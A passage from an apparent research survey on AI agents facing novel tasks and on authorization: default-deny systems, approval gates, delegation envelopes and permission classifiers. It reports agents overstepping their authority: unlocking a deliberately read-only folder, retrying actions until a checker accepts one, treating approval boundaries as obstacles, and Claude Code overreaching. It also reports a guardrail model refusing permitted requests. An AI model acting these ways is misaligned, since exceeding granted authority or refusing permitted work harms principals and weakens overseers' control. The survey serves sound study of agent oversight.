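3. Keep the changed task only if the original solution now fails, an adapted one works, and GPT-5.5 succeeds at least once.

On the largest of three test sets, seven models completed an average of 84% of the original tasks and 53% of the changed ones. Scores on the original tasks did not reliably predict scores on the changed ones. GPT-5.4-mini fell from 94.5% to 61.9%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell only from 89.4% to 74.2%. Because the researchers kept only changes that broke a working solution, the drop doesn't show how often ordinary software changes would cause failures. The selection also favours GPT-5.5, because it had to be able to solve every task.

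The failures came mostly after the agent had noticed that something had changed. In transcripts assessed by a judge based on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognized the change in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5% of attempts and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. Weaker agents more often repeated the command that had failed. When the instructions stated the change, agents recovered 72% of the lost performance on average, so part of the difficulty remained even when they had nothing to detect.

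Training on changed tasks helps models complete changed tasks they haven't seen. Qwen3-8B, a small model, completed 11.1% of unseen changed tasks after ordinary training and 29.5% when half its training tasks were changed versions of the other half. Its score on unchanged tasks also rose slightly.

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models look for changes at all. The agent chooses one of four actions for each case in a series, set in a field such as finance or healthcare. A hidden rule determines which action is best. Partway through the series, the rule changes without notice, with one factor replaced and the effect of another reversed. The agent can run unlimited trial cases to work out the rule.

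Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest of the eight models, with 67 on a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect choices score 100. GPT-6 Sol scored 62. The average score rose by about 6 points when the rule stayed the same, and by about 9 when models could keep the evidence from past cases. More investigation did not guarantee a better result, since DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ran an average of 113 different trial cases to Gemini's 88 but scored 53. The top four models ranked in the same order on the main score and on correctly identifying what had changed in the rule.

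This fits the terminal experiments better than SAIL-ON, where describing the change helped little. One possible reason is that in both newer tests the researchers chose changes that made the old strategy worse, so an agent could seldom do well by ignoring them.

### Requests outside a fixed list of intents

Many assistants choose from a list of procedures instead of planning. A banking assistant, for example, sorts each message into an intent such as "transfer" or "balance" and runs the matching procedure. If the message fits none of the intents, a closed-set classifier will still assign it one, and the assistant will run the wrong procedure.

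*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced CLINC150, the standard test for this problem. It has 150 intents in ten areas such as banking, travel and cooking, with 100 training, 20 validation and 30 test messages for each intent. A further 1,200 messages fit none of the intents, and 1,000 of these are for testing. Some of the 1,200 came from crowd workers who misunderstood which intent to write for, and others came from prompts on a wide range of topics.

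The out-of-scope messages therefore resemble the others in style and often in subject. "Send a text to mom saying i'm on my way" belongs to a known intent, but "create a contact labeled mom" does not. Larson and colleagues compared three ways of rejecting such messages: adding a 151st class for them, setting a threshold on the classifier's confidence, and first running a separate classifier to decide whether a message is in scope. The table shows results for BERT, the most accurate classifier on known intents. The larger set of out-of-scope examples has 250 messages instead of 100.

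| Method | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall |
|---|---|---|
| 151st class | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| 151st class, larger set of examples | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Confidence threshold | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Separate classifier, larger set of examples | 94.4% | 46.5% |

Recall is the share of out-of-scope messages that the system rejects. With the threshold, BERT classified nearly all the in-scope test messages correctly, but it assigned 477 of the 1,000 out-of-scope messages to some intent. Rasa, an open-source toolkit, had the highest recall of any system, at 66%, but its in-scope accuracy of 90.9% was lower than BERT's.

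Adding 14,750 Wikipedia sentences as out-of-scope examples helped some simpler classifiers but lowered BERT's recall from 46.5% to 40.4%. Encyclopedia sentences look nothing like requests to an assistant, so they were probably as little use as the photographs Dhamija and colleagues used to train a digit classifier to reject letters.

These scores are from 2019, and language models have improved a lot since, but researchers still use the data set. Erlygin and Zaytsev used it to test how well a system can rank its own decisions by risk. A score of 1 means the system ranks every mistake as riskier than every correct decision. Their method scored 0.73, while a method based only on how clear the message is scored 0.52.

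### When no tool fits

With each request, a modern assistant receives a list of tools, such as a weather service or a database search, and writes a call to the one it needs. The list can change between requests, so the model has to compare each request with the tools on the current list.

The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, the usual test of this skill, includes an "irrelevance" category in which none of the supplied tools fits the request, and the model passes if it makes no call. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) points out two weaknesses. The tools in that category often have nothing to do with the request, which makes the mismatch easy to spot. The test also does not measure what the model does instead of making a call, so a model that invents tomorrow's weather passes, as does one that says it cannot look it up.

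When2Call has 3,652 questions, each with four possible responses: answer directly, call a tool, ask for missing information, or say that it can't help. Every question needs a tool, so a direct answer is always made up. To make the mismatches difficult, the researchers used a language model to write requests that are related to the supplied tool but that the tool can't fulfill, such as asking for a student's grades when the only tool searches student records. For other questions, they removed one detail that the tool requires, so the right response is to ask for it. The test takes as the model's answer whichever of the four responses the model assigns the highest probability, adjusted for length, rather than having the model write a reply.

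The table shows some of the results. "Invented tool" gives how often the model chose to call a tool when the request came with none. The last two rows show the same small model before and after training on similar questions.

| Model | When2Call accuracy | Invented tool | Leaderboard, correct calls | Leaderboard, irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.1% | 57% | 68.3% | 36.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 49.2% | 23% | 69.3% | 61.1% |
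| xLAM 7B | 42.7% | 24% | 58.3% | 79.8% |
| Minitron 8B | 49.1% | 19% | 62.2% | 36.3% |
| Minitron 8B, trained on When2Call | 70.0% | 1.2% | 62.5% | 78.1% |

xLAM 7B had the highest irrelevance score of all the models tested but one of the lowest on When2Call. As with images, rejecting what is plainly unrelated says little about rejecting near misses. The larger Qwen model did no better than a version less than a tenth of its size, so scale alone did not solve the problem. Training did much more, and it did not make the model worse at calling tools that fit. Ross and colleagues suggest that ordinary training data contain many examples of calling tools and few of declining. Some of the gain on When2Call must come from practice with the same kind of generated question, but the rise in the irrelevance score, from 36.3% to 78.1%, shows that the habit carried over to another test.

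All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) examines whether newer models can judge when an applicable tool is worth using. GPT-5.5 called tools it did not need and failed to call ones it did. On made-up arithmetic problems, several models used the calculator almost every time, even when they could manage without it and using it made the result worse, so the presence of a tool alone seems to prompt a call.

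### Whether an action fits and whether it is allowed

CLINC150 includes the message "nuke all items on my todo list", and a classifier earns a point for assigning it to the intent for updating the list. The data set doesn't record who is asking, so the classifier earns the same point whether the list's owner or a visitor typed the message. When2Call likewise counts a tool call as correct when the tool suits the request and no required detail is missing. A system with perfect scores on both could still carry out requests from people who have no right to make them.

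In the game experiments, an agent learns the limits on its actions by trying to exceed them. If a Monopoly player builds on only one property when the new rule requires building on the whole group, the game cancels the move and the player learns the rule with little harm done. An agent that tests its authority the same way, by making a payment to see whether anyone objects, has already exceeded that authority if the payment wasn't allowed.

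The experiments by Singh and colleagues come closest to the issue, since one of their four kinds of change concerns which actions the computer permits. In their example, a folder the agent needs has become read-only, and they count restoring write access and finishing the task as a successful adaptation. This is reasonable if the folder is read-only by accident, but an administrator may have locked it on purpose. The grading script gives the same mark in both cases because it checks only whether the task is complete. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can complete a task by violating constraints. They suggest that their method could also build tests of whether an agent leaves "honeypots" alone, which are tempting resources planted behind an access boundary.

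## Authorization systems that refuse what no rule covers

An authorization system checks each action against a set of rules before it takes effect. The principal or an administrator sets the rules. An agent that finds a folder locked cannot unlock it on its own, because a separate program must first allow it. Nobody can write a rule for every action an agent might attempt, so the designer also has to choose what happens when no rule applies.

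*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) recommends "fail-safe defaults", meaning that a system refuses access unless some rule grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the principle to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965.

They argue that designers of a large system will always give some objects too little thought, so refusing access by default is safer. This default also makes mistakes easier to find. A faulty rule for granting permission tends to refuse legitimate requests, which people soon notice, while a faulty rule for excluding people tends to let someone in, which can go unnoticed in normal use.

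The argument that default deny makes mistakes easy to notice is weaker for agents. A person who is wrongly refused usually complains, but an agent may look for another way to finish its task, and then nobody learns of the faulty rule. Saltzer and Schroeder also insist on checking every access to every object. Default deny does not help if an agent without permission to use the email tool can send the same message from an unchecked command line.

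### Closed-world reasoning that rejects unfamiliar actions

Default deny is an instance of the closed-world assumption in logic. The system treats its list of permissions as complete, so if it cannot establish that a rule permits an action, it infers that the agent has no permission. The system therefore behaves like an open-set classifier, in that it can reject actions nobody described in advance.

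The closed-world assumption is safer for permissions than for flights. A timetable can omit a flight that exists, but a principal can make a list of permissions complete by deciding that the agent has no others. Refusing an unlisted action then correctly reflects the agent's authority, although the principal may have wanted the action and forgotten to list it.

A list of forbidden actions, by contrast, permits anything not on it. It resembles a classifier with an "other" class, which catches few negatives beyond those its designer collected. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for checking agents' actions as they happen, includes a sample rule that blocks any database query containing the words "DROP DATABASE". A query that deletes the tables one by one does much the same damage but does not match the rule. Under default deny, that query would run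 only if a rule permitted it.

Lists of forbidden actions are still useful alongside permissions. Errico uses them as hard limits that no explanation from the agent can override, so they can stop a disastrous action that an overly broad permission would have allowed.

### Outcomes other than yes and no

A system that only permits or refuses does not record why it refused. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), a standard for writing access rules, defines four outcomes. "Permit" and "deny" mean the rules settle the request. "Not applicable" means no policy applies to it, and "indeterminate" means the system could not evaluate it, for example because information was missing. A newer draft from OASIS keeps all four.

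Errico's specification for agents lets the system allow an action, deny it, modify it, defer it until more information arrives, or ask a person to approve it. Errico calls the last option "step-up" authorization.

Suppose a support agent wants to email a case summary to an outside partner. One rule permits email to partners on an approved list. Another forbids sending confidential attachments and overrides the first.

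| Circumstances | Outcome | What happens to the email |
|---|---|---|
| The partner is on the list and the attachment is not confidential | Permit | It goes out |
| The attachment is confidential | Deny | The system refuses it |
| The partner is not on the list and the attachment is not confidential | Not applicable (XACML) | It depends on how the system enforces decisions |
| The request lacks the recipient's address, which the rule requires | Indeterminate (XACML) | The agent's software may add the address and try again |
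| The attachment is unnecessary | Modify (Errico) | The system removes the attachment and sends the rest |
| The user's instruction could refer to either of two partners | Defer (Errico) | It waits until the system has more information |
| The partner is not on the list, but the user explicitly asked the agent to write to them | Step-up (Errico) | A person decides |

"Not applicable" is the closest equivalent of an unknown class. "Indeterminate" is more like a photo file that will not open, since the photo might well show a known class, such as a dog.

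XACML separates the program that reaches a decision from the one that enforces it, and allows several kinds of enforcement. A "deny-biased" enforcer refuses every request unless the decision is "permit", which is default deny. A "permit-biased" enforcer allows every request unless the decision is "deny", so the same policies work as a list of what is forbidden. The standard does not define what a basic enforcer does after "not applicable" or "indeterminate". Under identical rules, the email to the unlisted partner could therefore be sent or blocked, depending on the enforcer.

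Even deny-biased enforcement can let through a request with missing information. Suppose nobody has recorded whether the attachment is confidential. By default, XACML treats a missing detail as failing to match, so the prohibition does not apply and the permission for approved partners allows the email. If the rule's author marks the detail as required, the result is instead "indeterminate", and a deny-biased enforcer refuses the email.

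Errico's system also checks what the agent has already done. In one example, a user asks for a summary of quarterly sales for the company's leadership. The agent reads customers' personal data and then tries to email someone outside the company. It has permission for both actions, but a rule blocks external email after access to personal data.

### When to ask a person

Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary already used the term "prescript" for a rule that allows for human judgment before access. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an "Approval Gate" that first applies rules forbidding actions, then rules allowing low-risk ones. If no rule covers an action, the gate refers it to a person instead of refusing it.

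Asking a person to decide on actions that no rule covers works only if there are few of them. Huang and Zhou warn of approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" by reflex, and Errico notes that agents can take hundreds of actions a minute. If an agent takes 200 actions a minute and 1% of them match no rule, a person has to answer 120 approval requests an hour.

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the Open Agent Passport, which lists an agent's capabilities and spending limits. The system refuses any capability missing from the passport. It uses separate reason codes for missing capabilities and exceeded limits, so an operator can tell an unfamiliar action from an excessive one. The specification also includes an "escalate" outcome, which the reference version does not implement yet.

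Uchibeke, whose company APort Technologies developed the system, reports a test with human attackers. Social engineering succeeded against the model 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy, while none of 879 attempts succeeded under a restrictive one. This is good evidence that a check outside the model can stop actions that attackers have persuaded the model to take. However, a policy that refused everything would also block every attack, so the result does not show how much legitimate work the restrictive policy allowed.

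An approval can also go out of date. If a person approves a draft email and the agent then changes the recipient, the approval no longer matches the email being sent. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore ties each permission to one final version of an action. Its system distinguishes unknown, missing, expired and conflicting evidence to help people diagnose and fix the problem, but counts none of these in favour of permission.

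### From a refused action to a governed one

Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, use refusals to discover which rules are missing. They work at Aurite AI, and the paper describes the company's own system for controlling business agents. They argue that a vendor cannot list an agent's actions in advance, because a model chooses them while it runs, from tools that each customer supplies. With a fixed list, a customer whose agent needed to refund orders would have to wait for a new release. Each customer therefore keeps its own catalogue of action types, and the catalogue grows as follows:

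1. An agent attempts an action type that the catalogue does not define, such as a refund.
2. The system refuses the action.
3. It records the attempt and shows the record to an operator.
4. The operator decides whether to define the action type.
5. If the operator defines it, the customer's policies determine which refunds the agent may make.

The system keeps one row for each action type in each organization, however often agents attempt the action. Oswal and Cadeddu chose this because a person who gets a refusal usually reads the message and stops, while an agent may retry many times. If the table had one row per attempt, a single agent stuck in a loop could make it grow without limit.

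Each row contains the names of the action's parameters but not their values. For a refund, the names might be "order number", "amount" and "reason". Nobody has defined the action yet, so nobody has decided which values are safe to keep, and the table has no column for them. If the system fails to record the attempt, it still refuses the action.

This loop closely matches Bendale and Boult's definition of open-world recognition:

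| Open-world recognition | Oswal and Cadeddu's loop |
|---|---|
| Known classes | Action types in the customer's catalogue |
| Recognition functions | Looking up the requested type in the catalogue |
| Novelty detector | Finding no entry for it |
| The answer "unknown" | Refusing the action and recording the attempt |
| Labelling process | An operator reviewing the record |
| Incremental learner | The operator writing a definition and policies |

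The lookup is more reliable than a learned novelty detector because an action type is either in the catalogue or not. But it can't detect a new use of a known type. If an agent that normally sends case summaries emails the whole customer list to a stranger, the action type is still "send email", so a policy has to stop it.

Someone who labels a photo of a raccoon reports what the picture shows, whereas an operator who defines refunds decides what the agent should be able to do. A hundred attempted refunds show that the agent's current approach requires them, not that the company wants the agent to issue them. The operator also has less information than the labeller, because the row shows that a refund has an amount but not whether the agent tried to refund $20 or $20,000.

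Changing the catalogue can make old records hard to interpret, since "refund" may have meant something different last year. Oswal and Cadeddu therefore keep every version of a definition and link each record to the version that applied. A recognition system that merges or splits classes would need similar versioning to interpret its old labels.

They say the paper is not an evaluation, and they report no measured results from the few private pilots in which the system runs. They do describe some failures, including a record-verification component that verified nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. They also acknowledge that when the authorization service is down, every agent that depends on it stops.

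### Default deny and disclosure

Refusing unauthorized actions does not limit how much information the check itself collects. To decide whether an agent may email someone outside the company, the system must learn something about the recipient, and it also keeps a permanent record of the decision. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Separating Disclosure from Authorization*, a companion paper, sort the fields of each action into three groups:

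- Fields that a policy can use and that identify nobody, such as the number of attachments, reach the authorization service unchanged.
- Identifying fields that a policy needs reach it only in reduced form. For a recipient's address, this is the part after the @ sign.
- Fields that no policy needs, such as an email's subject and body, never leave the agent's own environment.

Suppose an administrator moves the subject line from the last group to the first. The subject of every later email then goes to the authorization service, and protected text starts entering the permanent record. Default deny gives no warning, because no policy has changed and the system has not refused any requests.

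Oswal and Cadeddu address this by applying a similar default to disclosure, so that any field nobody has classified is withheld. A customer can also cap what its agents disclose, and later changes to the catalogue cannot loosen that cap, but it is off unless someone turns it on.

A forbidden list can miss anything its writers did not foresee. An early version removed identifiers from file paths by looking for familiar formats, such as segments made up only of digits. It left "patient-record-778812" untouched because that name mixes letters and digits. The current version drops the last part of every path, which removes any identifier there, whatever its format, but means that policies can no longer be based on file type.

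### Delegation envelopes

The right decision about an action can depend on much more than its type. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) defines a delegation envelope as the set of actions an agent may take without asking. An action belongs to the envelope only if it meets four conditions, on meaning, evidence, method and authority. Armesto and Kolb illustrate these conditions with the request "Rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting."

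| Condition | What it settles | Rules in the travel example |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | What the user wants | Arrive before the meeting, in the same cabin unless someone approves a change |
| Evidence | What information the agent may rely on | Use the current booking, the current travel policy and airline availability less than 15 minutes old |
| Method | How the agent may proceed | Retrieve the booking, check the policy, compare flights and hold a fare if allowed |
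| Authority | What the agent may decide alone | Act alone only on domestic trips, in the same cabin, for at most $200 extra |

Within these limits, the agent may hold a fare and draft a message about the change, but it may not buy the ticket. Outside them, it must refer the matter to someone or do nothing. It must ask about cases at the boundary, such as a fare increase close to the cap. The definition does not specify how close, so somebody still has to decide whether the agent should ask about an increase of $195, which meets the written rule.

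The sample rules also show why the default matters. Under them, the agent must refer a case to someone if the trip is international, costs more than $200 extra or carries a visa risk. A domestic flight in a higher cabin for $150 more triggers none of these, but it does not meet the conditions for acting alone either. The definition of the envelope covers this gap by requiring a referral or no action for anything outside it. An agent that went ahead unless a trigger applied would wrongly book the flight.

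Judging the conditions often involves interpreting ordinary language, so Armesto and Kolb also give a version with probabilities. An action a is in the envelope if

Pr(all four conditions hold) ≥ α(R(a))

where R(a) is the severity of the action and α is a threshold that never falls as severity rises. Suppose the threshold is 80% for holding a fare and 99% for buying a ticket. If the agent is 95% sure of each condition, and the conditions are independent, the probability that all four hold is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. It may hold the fare but not buy the ticket. To buy it, the agent would need to be about 99.7% sure of each condition.

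The formula's decisions are only as reliable as its probabilities. An agent that has misunderstood the request may be just as confident as one that has understood it, much as a classifier can be confident that a raccoon is a dog. Raising the threshold would not stop that agent. Armesto and Kolb acknowledge that estimates of whether the conditions hold may be badly calibrated, but they offer no way to calibrate them.

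A separate condition covers sequences, because steps that are acceptable one at a time can be unacceptable together. An organization might let an employee draft payment instructions and approve payments, but not do both for the same payment. In the travel example, an agent could rebook one trip three times for $150 extra each time. Each rebooking would stay under the $200 cap, but the total would be $450. The sequence condition can limit running totals like this and the order of steps.

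Default deny is hard to apply to sequences of actions. With 20 permitted types of action, there are 3.2 million possible sequences of five steps, too many to review. A designer can require a fixed procedure, as in the travel example, but the agent then loses much of its flexibility. The designer can instead forbid particular combinations, as Errico does with external email after access to personal data, but this brings back a forbidden list, which misses combinations nobody thought of.

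Armesto and Kolb present a conceptual framework but do not evaluate it. They propose, but have not run, experiments to test whether clearer conditions help more than giving a model extra time to reason. Both are executives at Taller Technologies, which develops two systems they cite as illustrations.

### Unforeseen cases within the rules

In each of these designs, people still decide in advance which differences between actions matter. A default determines what happens to actions outside the rules, but an unforeseen action can also fall inside them:

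| Design | What people define in advance | An unforeseen case that the rules would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Oswal and Cadeddu | Action types, their fields and policies | An email to an approved partner that promises a refund the company never authorized |
| Uchibeke | Capabilities, limits and 21 sets of policies | A second payment of the same invoice, within the spending limit |
| Armesto and Kolb | Conditions, acceptable sources and a cap | A flight that lands five minutes before a meeting across town |

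The email in the first row passes because the authorization service never receives its body. The policy cannot distinguish it from a harmless email to the same recipient, just as the classifier that kept only body shape could not distinguish the raccoon from the dog. The flight in the last row satisfies the sample rule, which requires arrival before the meeting starts.

The breadth of each definition therefore matters as much as the default. The reference catalogue in Oswal and Cadeddu's companion paper classifies 19 fields across five action types, and a policy can distinguish actions only by what those fields record. One of Uchibeke's policies covers running system commands, a single action type that can include deleting files, sending data or installing software. If an operator permits it without tight limits on the commands, default deny will refuse little. Narrower types would restore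 some protection, but they would produce more refusals of ordinary work and more definitions for the operator to maintain. Oswal and Cadeddu recommend simpler checks inside the agent's own program when its actions are few and fixed, it stays within one trusted environment and no outsider needs proof of what it did.

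## Whether open-set rejection carries over to choosing actions

The systems in the previous section rely on definitions that people write, and an unforeseen case can fit those definitions. Open-set recognition suggests that an agent could instead learn the extent of its authority from cases its principal has approved, much as a classifier learns "dog" from photos. It would refer everything else to the principal.

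### Authority as a region of situations and actions

Each approved case is a pair (s, a). The situation s covers what the agent knows when it acts, including the request, the records it has read and the steps it has already taken. The action a includes details such as the amount and the recipient. A function φ turns each pair into a point in a feature space. If the principal has approved n pairs, the agent may take action a in situation s when

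min over i of ‖φ(s, a) − φ(sᵢ, aᵢ)‖ ≤ r

and must refer the case to the principal otherwise. The accepted region consists of n balls of radius r, so it is bounded. Cases that the principal has refused serve as known unknowns and can tighten the boundary. A delegation envelope also marks out a region of actions, but people write its conditions, whereas here the agent infers the region from examples.

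The main argument for the proposal is that nobody can list every situation in advance. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) examined airline and retail tasks in which agents must follow a written policy. In both, it found cases where the policy gave no answer or contradicted itself, so a competent agent could justify more than one action. For example, agents disagreed about whether a customer who upgrades the cabin first may then change the flight. A human employee could ask a supervisor. *PolicyBank* (2026) describes a related gap, in which an agent correctly follows a clause restricting cancellations but fails a customer who reasonably expected their insurance to cover the cancellation.

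If no instruction covers an action, an agent should not assume the action is permitted, because whoever gave the instructions made no decision about it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a permission classifier that follows this principle. The classifier checks the actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user authorizes it.

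Some evidence also suggests that people's past decisions predict their later ones. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share in scenarios about health, finance, entertainment and other areas. They predicted each person's further decisions from that person's earlier ones and from those of similar participants. The predictions were right 85.1% of the time, or 66.9% without the person's earlier decisions. Of the high-confidence predictions, 94.4% were right.

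This is close to the proposal, since a system that declines to predict could refer the case instead. But the scenarios were hypothetical and covered only data sharing, and even among the confident predictions, about one in 18 was wrong.

### Two invoices

Suppose a company lets an agent pay invoices under $500 from known suppliers. The agent describes each invoice by two features, the amount in hundreds of dollars and a score from 0 to 10 for how much the layout differs from the supplier's usual one. The company has approved three invoices from a printing firm, for $450, $470 and $490, all in the usual layout. These invoices lie at (4.5, 0), (4.7, 0) and (4.9, 0), and r is 1.

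A new invoice for $480 arrives in the usual layout. It lies at (4.8, 0), only 0.1 from an approved case, so the agent pays it. But the printing firm has just been sold to an owner the company has decided not to do business with.

Another invoice, for $460, looks unfamiliar because the printer has new accounting software. It lies at (4.6, 6), about 6 from the nearest approved case, so the agent refers it even though the company's instruction clearly permits the payment.

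| Invoice | What the company would want | Distance from approved cases | Written rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $480, usual layout, new owner | Ask first | Pay | Pay |
| $460, new layout | Pay | Refer | Pay |

The distance test misjudges both invoices, while the written rule gets one right. Raising r to 6.1 would let the agent pay the $460 invoice, but it would also let the agent pay a $1,000 invoice in the usual layout, which is only 5.1 from an approved case.

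The designer could add a feature for ownership so that the agent would detect this sale, but the next surprise might be a lawsuit or a supplier run by an employee's relative, so the designer would again have to list situations in advance. If the designer added a feature for everything that might matter, every invoice would be new in some respect and the agent would refer them all. And no choice of features can reveal the sale if news of it never reaches the agent.

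It is also unclear whether the original instruction covers the $480 invoice. "Known supplier" could mean the account, the firm or its owners. The company may never have considered the difference, so the past approvals can't show which meaning applies.

### Small changes that reverse permission

A small change in an action's features can change whether it is permitted. A spending limit might allow a payment of $499.99 and forbid one of $500. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that distance can be enough to tell known inputs from unknown ones, but their proof requires a guaranteed gap between the two, and a spending limit leaves almost no gap between permitted and forbidden payments.

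*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test with 50 scenarios, each of which places one operation, with fixed details, in four contexts. The evidence permits the operation in two of the contexts but not in the other two. For instance, a refund may be allowed while a delegation is active and forbidden once someone has revoked it. A detector that used only the operation would give the same answer in all four contexts and be wrong in half of them.

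A defender of the proposal can reply that the situation is part of the pair, so the revocation can also be a feature. Language models that read such evidence can do very well. Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS Safeguard, an OpenAI guardrail model, were both right in all 160 test contexts. On 1,215 requests from public examples of access-control policies, Qwen3.5-27B was right 99.1% of the time, while Safeguard was right 84.2% and refused 174 of the 767 permitted requests.

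However, a model passes this test by working out what a grant implies rather than by measuring resemblance. Qwen3.5-27B approved only one forbidden request, in which Bob owned a document and wanted to view the folder that contained it. Owning a document gives no right to view its folder, however similar requests for the two may look.

Resemblance also did poorly on a related task, sorting agents' tools by consequences such as spending money or deleting something. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), matching each tool to the one with the most similar text agreed with human labels less often than a language model did, because similarly worded tools can have different consequences.

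### Permitted steps and forbidden totals

As with the repeated rebookings in the travel example, two $480 invoices for one printing job could each be accepted but together exceed what the company meant to delegate. Armesto and Kolb note that a supervisor can also approve a whole workflow whose steps would not be authorized on their own, so a region built from single steps can be too wide or too narrow.

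Since the situation includes earlier steps, the agent could compare whole histories instead. But most histories would be far from any approved one, so the agent would refer nearly every decision.

A better reply is to limit the total directly. Huang and Zhou describe nested limits, including restricted network access and spending caps, for actions that are safe individually but dangerous together. A cap of $2,000 a month on all the agent's payments would apply to any combination of invoices, including unforeseen ones. Such a cap works only for harms that someone can add up, and confidential facts that become revealing when combined have no comparable running total.

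### Searching for an action that passes

Unlike a classifier, which receives its inputs from elsewhere, an agent chooses which actions to propose. Suppose there are 20 ways to finish a task, only one of them authorized, and the detector wrongly accepts 5% of unauthorized actions. On average, it will accept about one of the 19 unauthorized options. An option that passes then has only about an even chance of being authorized, even though the detector is rarely wrong about any single option. An agent that tries options until one passes can therefore end up taking an unauthorized action without intending to deceive.

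In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) write that training an agent to complete tasks encourages it to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. For OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, they therefore use a separate agent whose only job is to judge proposed actions that cross the boundary. Anthropic's classifier also doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action.

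Limiting the number of attempts helps too. Anthropic's system stops the agent after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. In the example, the chance that at least one unauthorized attempt would pass is 14% for three independent attempts, compared with 62% for all 19. Real attempts are seldom independent, so these figures are only a guide. The drawback of a limit is that many second attempts are legitimate. In OpenAI's own use, Codex found an acceptable way to continue after more than half of its refusals.

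### When waiting does harm

Referring an invoice is not free. The supplier may charge a late fee or stop deliveries while the company's accountant is on holiday.

The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a design for shared work between people and agents, offers a partial remedy. In one of its examples, a customer has two active orders but mentions cancelling only one. The agent asks a person to choose from a few options, and a default applies if nobody answers within a set time.

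The choice of default then matters a great deal. If the default is to do nothing, the late fee still applies. A default of paying again treats silence as permission, unless the company chose it beforehand for this kind of case. That choice would be an ordinary permission, and someone would have had to foresee the case to write it.

### Reviewers who stop reading

The proposal sends every unfamiliar case to a person and assumes the person will consider it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. To find out how closely people read the prompts, the company had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

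The testers caught 13.6% of these commands. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers stopped six that the classifier let through.

The company was evaluating its own product. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and people with more to lose might read more carefully. Still, a decline from 17% to 5% is hard to explain by low stakes alone.

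One answer is for the agent to ask for approval less often and cover more with each request. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of single permission requests. But asking less often does not guarantee that people review more carefully, as Yan found in an experiment with 113 people who had no professional software background. They all supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group approved actions one at a time, another had a model review them, and a third wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of consequence.

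The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 per person. But the group using rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group asked to approve each action, and 14.5 points less than the model did. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under the rules.

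### Who may extend the region

In open-world recognition, a system can form new classes by itself and still be useful. But an agent that adds its own accepted cases to its list of examples gives itself more authority. With r at 1, or $100, an agent that starts from the approved $490 invoice could pay one for $580 and record it as an example. After four more steps of $90, it could pay an invoice for $940, although the company approved only the one for $490.

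Counting only the principal's own approvals as examples stops the drift, but it doesn't settle how far each approval extends. In recognition, a designer chooses r to reduce errors, but when the system chooses actions, r determines how much authority each approval grants. The principal therefore has to choose r, and few people could say which actions fall within a distance of 1 from an approved action in a feature space.

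Approvals are also unreliable examples. If an agent had learned from the participants in Yan's experiment, the 133 approved actions would have become part of its authorized region, and it would have stopped asking about similar ones. Approving an action authorizes that action, but a hurried click is poor evidence that the person decided to authorize all similar ones.

Wu and colleagues' method has a further problem because it uses other people's decisions. What similar users allow may predict well what someone would say if asked, but one customer's consent cannot authorize an agent to use another customer's account.

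### Error rates of permission classifiers

Anthropic and OpenAI now use models to make many of the decisions about whether to allow an action. Their tests measure the share of unauthorized or dangerous actions that the models allow and the share of acceptable actions that they block.

Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude Code had overreached during employees' sessions, and on 10,000 ordinary actions. The first stage, a quick filter, missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions and needlessly flagged 8.5% of the ordinary ones. The second stage, a slower check of whatever the filter flagged, cut needless blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. With only 52 cases, the 95% confidence interval for that 17% runs from about 9% to 30%.

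In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the risky action but wrongly concluded that something the user had said authorized it. For example, it could mistake a request to "clean up" a proposed code change for permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to correct this through the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The familiarity hypothesis predicts a similar error with images, where familiar features can lead a classifier to accept something new.

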